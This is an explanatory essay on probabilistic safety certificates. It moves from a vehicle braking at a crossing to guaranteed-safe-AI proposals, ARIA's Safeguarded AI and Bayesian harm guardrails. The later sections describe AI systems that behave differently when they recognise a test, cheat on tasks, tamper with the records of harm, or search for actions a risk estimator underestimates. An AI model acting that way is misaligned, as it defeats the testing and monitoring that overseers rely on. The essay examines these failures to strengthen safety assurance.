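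The engineers can also calculate how small the doubt has to be. If the limit on the total risk is 0.001 and β is 0.0001, d · h must stay below about 0.0009. With h = 0.1, d must be below 0.9%, or about 0.13% for each of the seven premises on average. The engineers then have to say whether they are that sure of all seven, which is easier to debate than an exact value for d.

A premise can also be false without doing any harm. At least one is almost always strictly false, because no road has exactly the same skid probability every day. Ord and colleagues therefore ask whether a model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for its purpose, rather than whether it is correct. For the certificate, d should be the probability that a premise fails badly enough to invalidate the bound. A false premise may even make the vehicle safer than the model predicts, but when β is 0.0001, the true risk can be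 only slightly lower, while it can be much higher.

A safety margin can absorb small violations. Suppose the engineers widen all the intervals, which raises β from 0.0001 to 0.0005, but the bound now holds in half of the cases where it would have failed. With h = 0.1, the total falls from 0.0021 to 0.0015, so the certificate with the larger β is better. How much a margin helps depends on how large violations tend to be. In Bailey's data on physical constants, more than a third of the differences that exceeded two standard uncertainties also exceeded five, so a margin sized for moderate errors would have failed to cover many large ones.

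### Listing assumptions and what would defeat them

Engineers in safety-critical industries set out their evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. In an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call Assurance 2.0, assessors check the argument's logic and look for defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) also cover the doubts that remain afterwards and the risks those doubts pose.

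The engineers can keep such a list as an assumption register. With invented figures that add up to the 2% and 0.002 used above, the vehicle's register might look like this:

| Premise | Possible defeater | Chance that it is false | Chance of a collision if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list of next states is complete | The brakes sometimes fail to respond | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.0008 |
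| The recorded state is complete | Drivers avoided ice that no sensor records | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| The probabilities do not change | The site repaves the crossing | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| The other four premises | Various | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

The engineers are more confident that the list of next states is complete than that the recorded state is complete, but an unlisted outcome contributes more to the risk. A second brake circuit might therefore reduce the total risk more than another sensor would. The sum of the contributions is a valid upper bound on the total risk even if one cause makes several premises fail together.

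### Conservative Bayesian bounds

Experts can rarely give a complete prior for a system's failure probability, but they may be willing to say that they are 98% sure it is below some value. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show how to use such a statement. Let 1−x be the expert's confidence that the failure probability is below y, taking all doubts about assumptions into account. In the worst case that fits this belief, the failure probability is y with probability 1−x, and the system is otherwise certain to fail. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

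(1−x) · y + x = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.02 and y = 0.0001, this is about 0.0201, as before. The expert's x takes the place of d + δ.

When engineers are 99% confident in a claim, x = 0.01, so the formula's bound on the failure probability is at least 0.01, however small the claimed probability is. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes engineers who are 99% confident that a failure probability is below 0.00001 and conclude that they can safely treat it as 0.001, which is ten times too low. To justify 0.001, they would need about 99.9% confidence that the probability is below 0.00001.

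Bishop and colleagues note that 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.001, provided that the tests represent real use and would reveal every failure. If an assessor has a 2% doubt about these assumptions, the guaranteed confidence falls to about 97%, and further testing cannot raise it above 98%.

Successful operation can still rule out the most pessimistic possibilities. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes, reports the worst result over all priors that fit the expert's beliefs, as in the example of winter and summer driving. For an expert who is 98% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0001, the worst case changes as follows:

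| Demands without a failure | Highest probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0201 |
| 10 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.00017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00011 |

The first few successes help so much because they rule out a system that fails nearly every time. But the calculation assumes that every demand has the same, independent probability of failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to experts who doubt independence, using a broader model and again looking for the worst case. If the doubt concerns a condition that has not occurred yet, such as a blocked drain at the crossing, even 1,000 successes provide little evidence about it.

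When confidence falls short, a safety case can also rely less on the doubtful part. The emergency shutdown software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor originally had to have a failure probability no higher than 0.0001. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, so a review looked at what the whole plant needed. It found that 0.001 was enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler hardware backup that could support a stronger claim. Later operational tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence. Such a backup compensates for doubt about the software only if the same false premise would not make both fail.

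## What such guarantees contribute to safety claims about AI systems

The vehicle's certificate combines a limit on skidding, a model of how the vehicle responds to braking, and a computation that checks the limit against the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same structure for advanced AI and calls the approach guaranteed safe AI. It needs a safety specification that defines acceptable effects mathematically, a world model, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound. The verifier's result is explicitly relative to the world model. If that model is learned from data, the result depends on the same kinds of premises as the vehicle's certificate.

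### What the proposal asks of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. This history is a good reason to model structures, but it doesn't show that comparable models of people or economies are possible.

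The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of caution. It has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, which people can express as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which they cannot. People should be able to inspect it and see when its assumptions hold. It need not be complete, since the specification determines how much detail it needs.

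The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 has a black-box simulator learned from data. Level 3 has a causal model that machine learning may have helped to produce and that experts have fully audited. Level 4 has a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

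An audit protects less than this ranking suggests when the model's numbers come from data. An expert could read the vehicle's two-outcome model in a minute and find nothing wrong, because the ice is missing from both the records and the model.

### Where the research stands in 2026

The British research agency ARIA funds this approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme at first aimed to show that AI could run safety-critical physical and business operations under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for this, because general models had improved faster than expected. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second call for physical applications and put £22 million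 into eight cybersecurity projects.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, the new director, Ammann, still lists energy grids and medical devices among later applications. Cybersecurity comes first partly because, in an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

A proof about software relies mainly on the rules of a programming language and a processor, which people wrote down and nobody has to estimate from 100,000 observations. The cybersecurity projects could therefore succeed without showing that anyone can justify the premises of a learned world model. They could still make proofs much easier to produce, and Ammann expects that trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

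Research on learned world models has mostly pursued better prediction. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, writes that the models often leave out operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and causal dependencies. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to predict what happens if visibility worsens on a given road. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls for combining learned models with control theory or formal verification, but states that the gap between simulation and reality can never be fully closed.

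### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not.

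The vehicle's certificate replaced the question of whether the vehicle is safe with the question of whether seven premises are true. That is progress if the premises are easier to check. It is hard to judge directly whether the chance of a skid over ten approaches is below 14%, but a site manager can find out whether anyone inspects the drain. Threat modelling is instead used to find outcomes missing from the model, such as brakes that do not respond. The model can then compute how the known hazards combine.

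Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small AI model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle. This objection is weaker against the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows the verifier to check the system's outputs instead of its internal workings.

A more serious doubt is whether adequate models of complex environments are possible at all. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Such a proof would require biological knowledge that nobody has. A defender can narrow the specification to require only that the machine make no sequences outside an approved list. Proving this requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. Whoever writes the list must then judge which sequences are safe, and the proof does not cover mistakes in the list.

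Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is a good reason to write the model down, but an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not show that the models a verifier needs are possible, because a system can succeed at its plans with a model that predicts common events well and rare harms badly, and people may be unable to read that model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

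### The defenders' replies and the premises

Defenders also answer that a model can be useful without being exact. A sound over-approximation is a set of possible behaviours that is certain to include the true one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people this way, with a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them.

An interval MDP works the same way and has the same difficulty. The width of the set has to be based on something other than the records, as with the 30% limit on approaches where pedestrians step out late. If the set is too wide, the bound is useless.

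Another reply is to restrict the guarantee to domains that people understand well. I think this is the best reply, because it lets engineers change the world to fit the model. A barrier keeps pedestrians off the crossing, regular inspections limit how long the drain stays blocked, and a fixed speed removes the need for a formula that relates speeds. The guarantee then covers only the restricted domain, and someone has to keep the system inside it.

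Defenders also rely on checks during operation. Ammann's thesis includes monitors that compare new observations with the model, and systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified together. As the vehicle figures showed, such a monitor may need several skids to detect a change, so it protects much better against repeated minor harms than against a single catastrophe.

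| Premise | Wider set of behaviours | Restricted domain | Checks during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true system is in the model class | Helps if someone knows how wrong the formula can be | Can make the formula unnecessary | Reveal errors under the conditions that occur |
| The analyst knows the possible next states | Does not add unlisted outcomes | Can make some outcomes physically impossible | Reveal an outcome once it has happened |
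| The recorded state is complete | Helps if someone can limit the hidden factor's effect | Can remove the factor or add a sensor | Reveal only its effect on outcomes |
| The probabilities do not change | Covers changes up to a known size | Maintenance can limit change | Detect a change after a delay |
| The environment in use is the one that produced the data | Covers differences up to a known size | Can confine use to the recorded site | Detect a difference after a delay |
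| Samples are independent or mix quickly | Needs a limit on how long conditions last | Allows random sampling of times and vehicles | Cannot repair the old interval |
| The analyst used the data only as planned | Helps if the analyst listed all candidates | No help | Provide fresh data |

### Bounding harm with many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of complete theories of how the world produces the data. Each theory gives a probability of harm for every action. Each also has a prior weight, unlike the values inside an interval. Before the system acts, a guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any credible theory gives for the action, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

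To decide which theories are credible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guarantee requires

α < δ · P(true theory),

where P is the prior weight. With probability at least 1−δ, the true theory then stays in the credible set at every step, so the guardrail never understates the true probability of harm.

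The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also underlies confidence sequences. If the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of its posterior weight does not rise on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, this reciprocal therefore never reaches 1/δ times its starting value, so the true theory always keeps more than δ times its prior weight, enough to stay in the set. Like a confidence level, the guarantee holds for a fixed true theory, although the method computes posterior weights.

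The data don't have to be independent or come from an unchanging process, because a theory can include dependence and change. Suppose the engineers give 1% weight to the theory that the site will repave the crossing when the automatic controller takes over, raising the skid probability to 0.034, and 99% to the theory that it stays at 0.01. Both theories fit the old records equally well, so the repaving theory keeps its 1% however long the records are. With δ = 0.01, α has to be below 0.0001 to cover the repaving theory. That theory then stays in the set, and the guardrail blocks hard braking because 0.034 exceeds the limit of 0.02. The engineers couldn't get this warning from an interval computed from the old records.

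The protection depends on which theories the engineers thought to include. A theory they left out, such as one in which the drain can block, has zero prior weight, and no data can raise it. If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior weight moves to the listed theories that are closest to the truth overall, which may still be badly wrong about a rare harm. The engineers also have to choose α without knowing the true theory's prior weight.

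Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions and learned from the rewards. An unusually high reward caused an explosion and ended the run, to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. The test used 1,024 theories with equal prior weight, so 99% confidence would require α below about 0.00001. With small values of α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but collected little reward, while with values near 1 it blocked few actions and explosions were common. Intermediate values performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages over the theories and has no such guarantee.

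Safety also depends on the guardrail's threshold. At a threshold of 10%, even a guardrail that used the true theory would allow actions with a 10% probability of harm. If every action carried that risk, the agent would die in about 93% of 25-step runs.

Bengio and colleagues also raise a problem with the records of harm. A theory that predicts whether harm occurs and a theory that predicts whether somebody records harm will agree as long as the recording works, so the data cannot separate them. If an AI system tampers with the recording, later data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering as a harm, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt while both theories are still in the credible set.

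### Optimising against the model's errors

As long as the true dynamics lie in the learned set, the worst-case bound covers every policy, so the guarantee does not depend on how the system chooses its actions. When a premise fails, that choice matters, because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety.

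Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways to approach the crossing. The model gives the correct skid probability of 0.015 for 990 of them. For the other ten it gives 0.005, but the true probability is 0.3. A planner compares some of these plans, chosen at random, and picks one with the lowest predicted risk:

| Plans compared | Chance of picking one of the ten | Average predicted risk | Average true risk |
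|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0149 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.0140 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 65% | 0.0085 | 0.201 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.0050 | 0.300 |

As the planner compares more plans, the plan it chooses becomes more dangerous even though it looks safer. A check on randomly chosen plans would find the model right 99% of the time. If a false premise leads to a collision in one case in ten with an ordinary controller, that share could be much higher with a strong optimiser, which would raise the total risk.

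Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to reduce optimisation pressure. Once the vehicle's predicted risk is below 0.02, lowering it further has no benefit, but arriving sooner may. The verifier removes the plans it identifies as dangerous, but if dangerous plans tend to be fast, a planner that favours speed may choose one the verifier missed.

Wide intervals offer some protection because an action with few records gets a high worst-case risk. They do not help when a plan looks well documented but the records omit a relevant condition, such as ice. A second model may catch such an error, but only if it does not share the first model's data and assumptions. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) adds that an attacker could corrupt the model so that an unsafe action appears certified.

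Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper ends with the open question of how to prevent an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It describes a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data and never receives a reward for what its predictions cause. To be dangerous in the paper's sense, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not favour them.

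The guarantee in this paper is relative to the posterior given the available data, not to the real world. The paper explicitly excludes errors caused by too little data. An agent that uses the predictor as a guardrail could exploit those errors, even if they are random, by proposing actions until it finds one whose harm the predictor underestimates.

### Systems that recognise a test

A capable AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and its test results then don't represent how it behaves in use. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice.

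A model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, so the percentages may differ on other tasks.

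Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests that the system recognises as tests, and it takes the shortcut in 70 of them. With δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.12. If the rate in use is 0.34, it lies far outside that interval. The error resembles the one in the example of the drivers who could see the ice. The system's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested, and how often it believes this differs between the records and use.

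One argument for guaranteed safe AI is that a verifier that checks each proposed action against a model of the environment does not need to predict what the AI system will propose. If the true dynamics lie in the learned set, the bound also covers a policy that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

The advantage is smaller when AI behaviour is part of the world model. Other AI agents in the environment may recognise when they are being tested, and so may an AI component whose error rate the developers estimated from tests. A system can also influence the model through its actions during data collection. If it avoids certain actions, the developers may have to predict the results of those actions with a formula, which can be as wrong as the one for skids at 40 km/h.

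### A vehicle at a crossing and an agent among people

The vehicle is a favourable case because it has one relevant action and two or three possible outcomes, engineers understand the physics, and the site can control who uses the crossing. Even so, a sound certificate required random braking, knowledge of the weather, inspections and a limit on how pedestrians respond.

An AI agent that buys supplies for the same site would write to sellers, negotiate and pay. Nobody can list all the replies it might receive, or write equations for how a seller responds to an argument. The sellers' intentions and financial problems are hidden and may last for months. One shortage can affect every negotiation in the same week, so a thousand conversations may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. Sellers also learn how the agent bargains, and some may start using their own AI agents,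 so the agent's success changes the environment that produced the data.

A cautious model could allow the sellers to do anything, but then the worst case includes fraud in every transaction and the bound is useless. A narrower model must rely on limits on human behaviour that hold for as long as the agent operates. Small model errors also add up over time, as small shifts did for the vehicle. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most 0.0001 per step and the agent takes 1,000 steps a day. The bound that Dalrymple and colleagues use then guarantees only a 5% chance that a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for thirty days. Nobody has a good way to establish that the error is even that small for negotiations with people.

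The methods now available for language-model agents mostly support narrower claims. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover one step or a short horizon. The survey also reports a study in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Translating ordinary-language instructions into formal specifications is also error-prone, because the specifications are usually well-formed but often do not match the meaning of the instructions.

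A developer can still prove useful things about parts of the agent's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining strong models of engineered components with weaker models of social ones. The purchasing agent's payment software is an engineered component, and proving that it enforces a spending limit requires no model of the sellers. The proof holds however clever the agent is, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

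### How to word an honest claim

"We are 99% certain that the vehicle is safe" is wrong in several ways. It turns the confidence level into a probability about one vehicle, drops the remaining skid risk, and omits the premises. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) asks that formal evidence show how the verified model corresponds to the implemented system and make its assumptions traceable. For the vehicle, a claim that does this could read as follows, with invented dates:

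> Between 1 March 2023 and 24 November 2025, the vehicle braked hard at this crossing 100,000 times, always at 20 km/h and on randomly chosen approaches, and skidded 1,000 times. If the premises below hold, our procedure gives a wrong interval in at most 1% of data collections. For these data, it puts the skid probability at no more than 0.0151 per approach, which is below the site's limit of 0.02. The model records only whether the vehicle stopped or skidded, and does not include ice, tyre wear or load. We assume that no other outcome is possible, that brakings are independent, and that the skid probability was constant and stays the same in use. If outcomes on the same day have a correlation above about 0.028, the data no longer support the limit. We fixed the model and the analysis before collecting the data. In our judgement, there is a 2% chance that one of these premises fails badly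 enough to invalidate the bound, and the attached register gives our reasons. A monitor checks every approach. If the skid probability rises to 0.05, we expect an alarm after about 220 approaches and 11 skids on average, and human drivers then take over. This claim expires after one year, or earlier if the site repaves the crossing or changes the approach speed.

A reader who distrusts the claim can see where to object. For example, someone who knows that the site changed its tyre supplier in 2024 can question whether the skid probability stayed constant, without checking any mathematics.

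The purchasing agent's developer cannot honestly fill in the same form for "the agent will not cause financial harm", because the list of outcomes and the limits on human behaviour would be guesses. The developer could claim something smaller:

> The payment service rejects every payment above 500 euros unless a person has approved it. Our proof covers the current version of the service's code. It assumes that the hardware runs the code correctly, that only authorised people can record an approval, and that the agent has no other way to pay. We log every payment and review the log daily. We make no claim about what the agent writes to sellers, or about whether people approve its payments for good reasons.

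The agent could still make a hundred payments of 499 euros in one afternoon without violating this claim, so the site should also ask for a daily limit.
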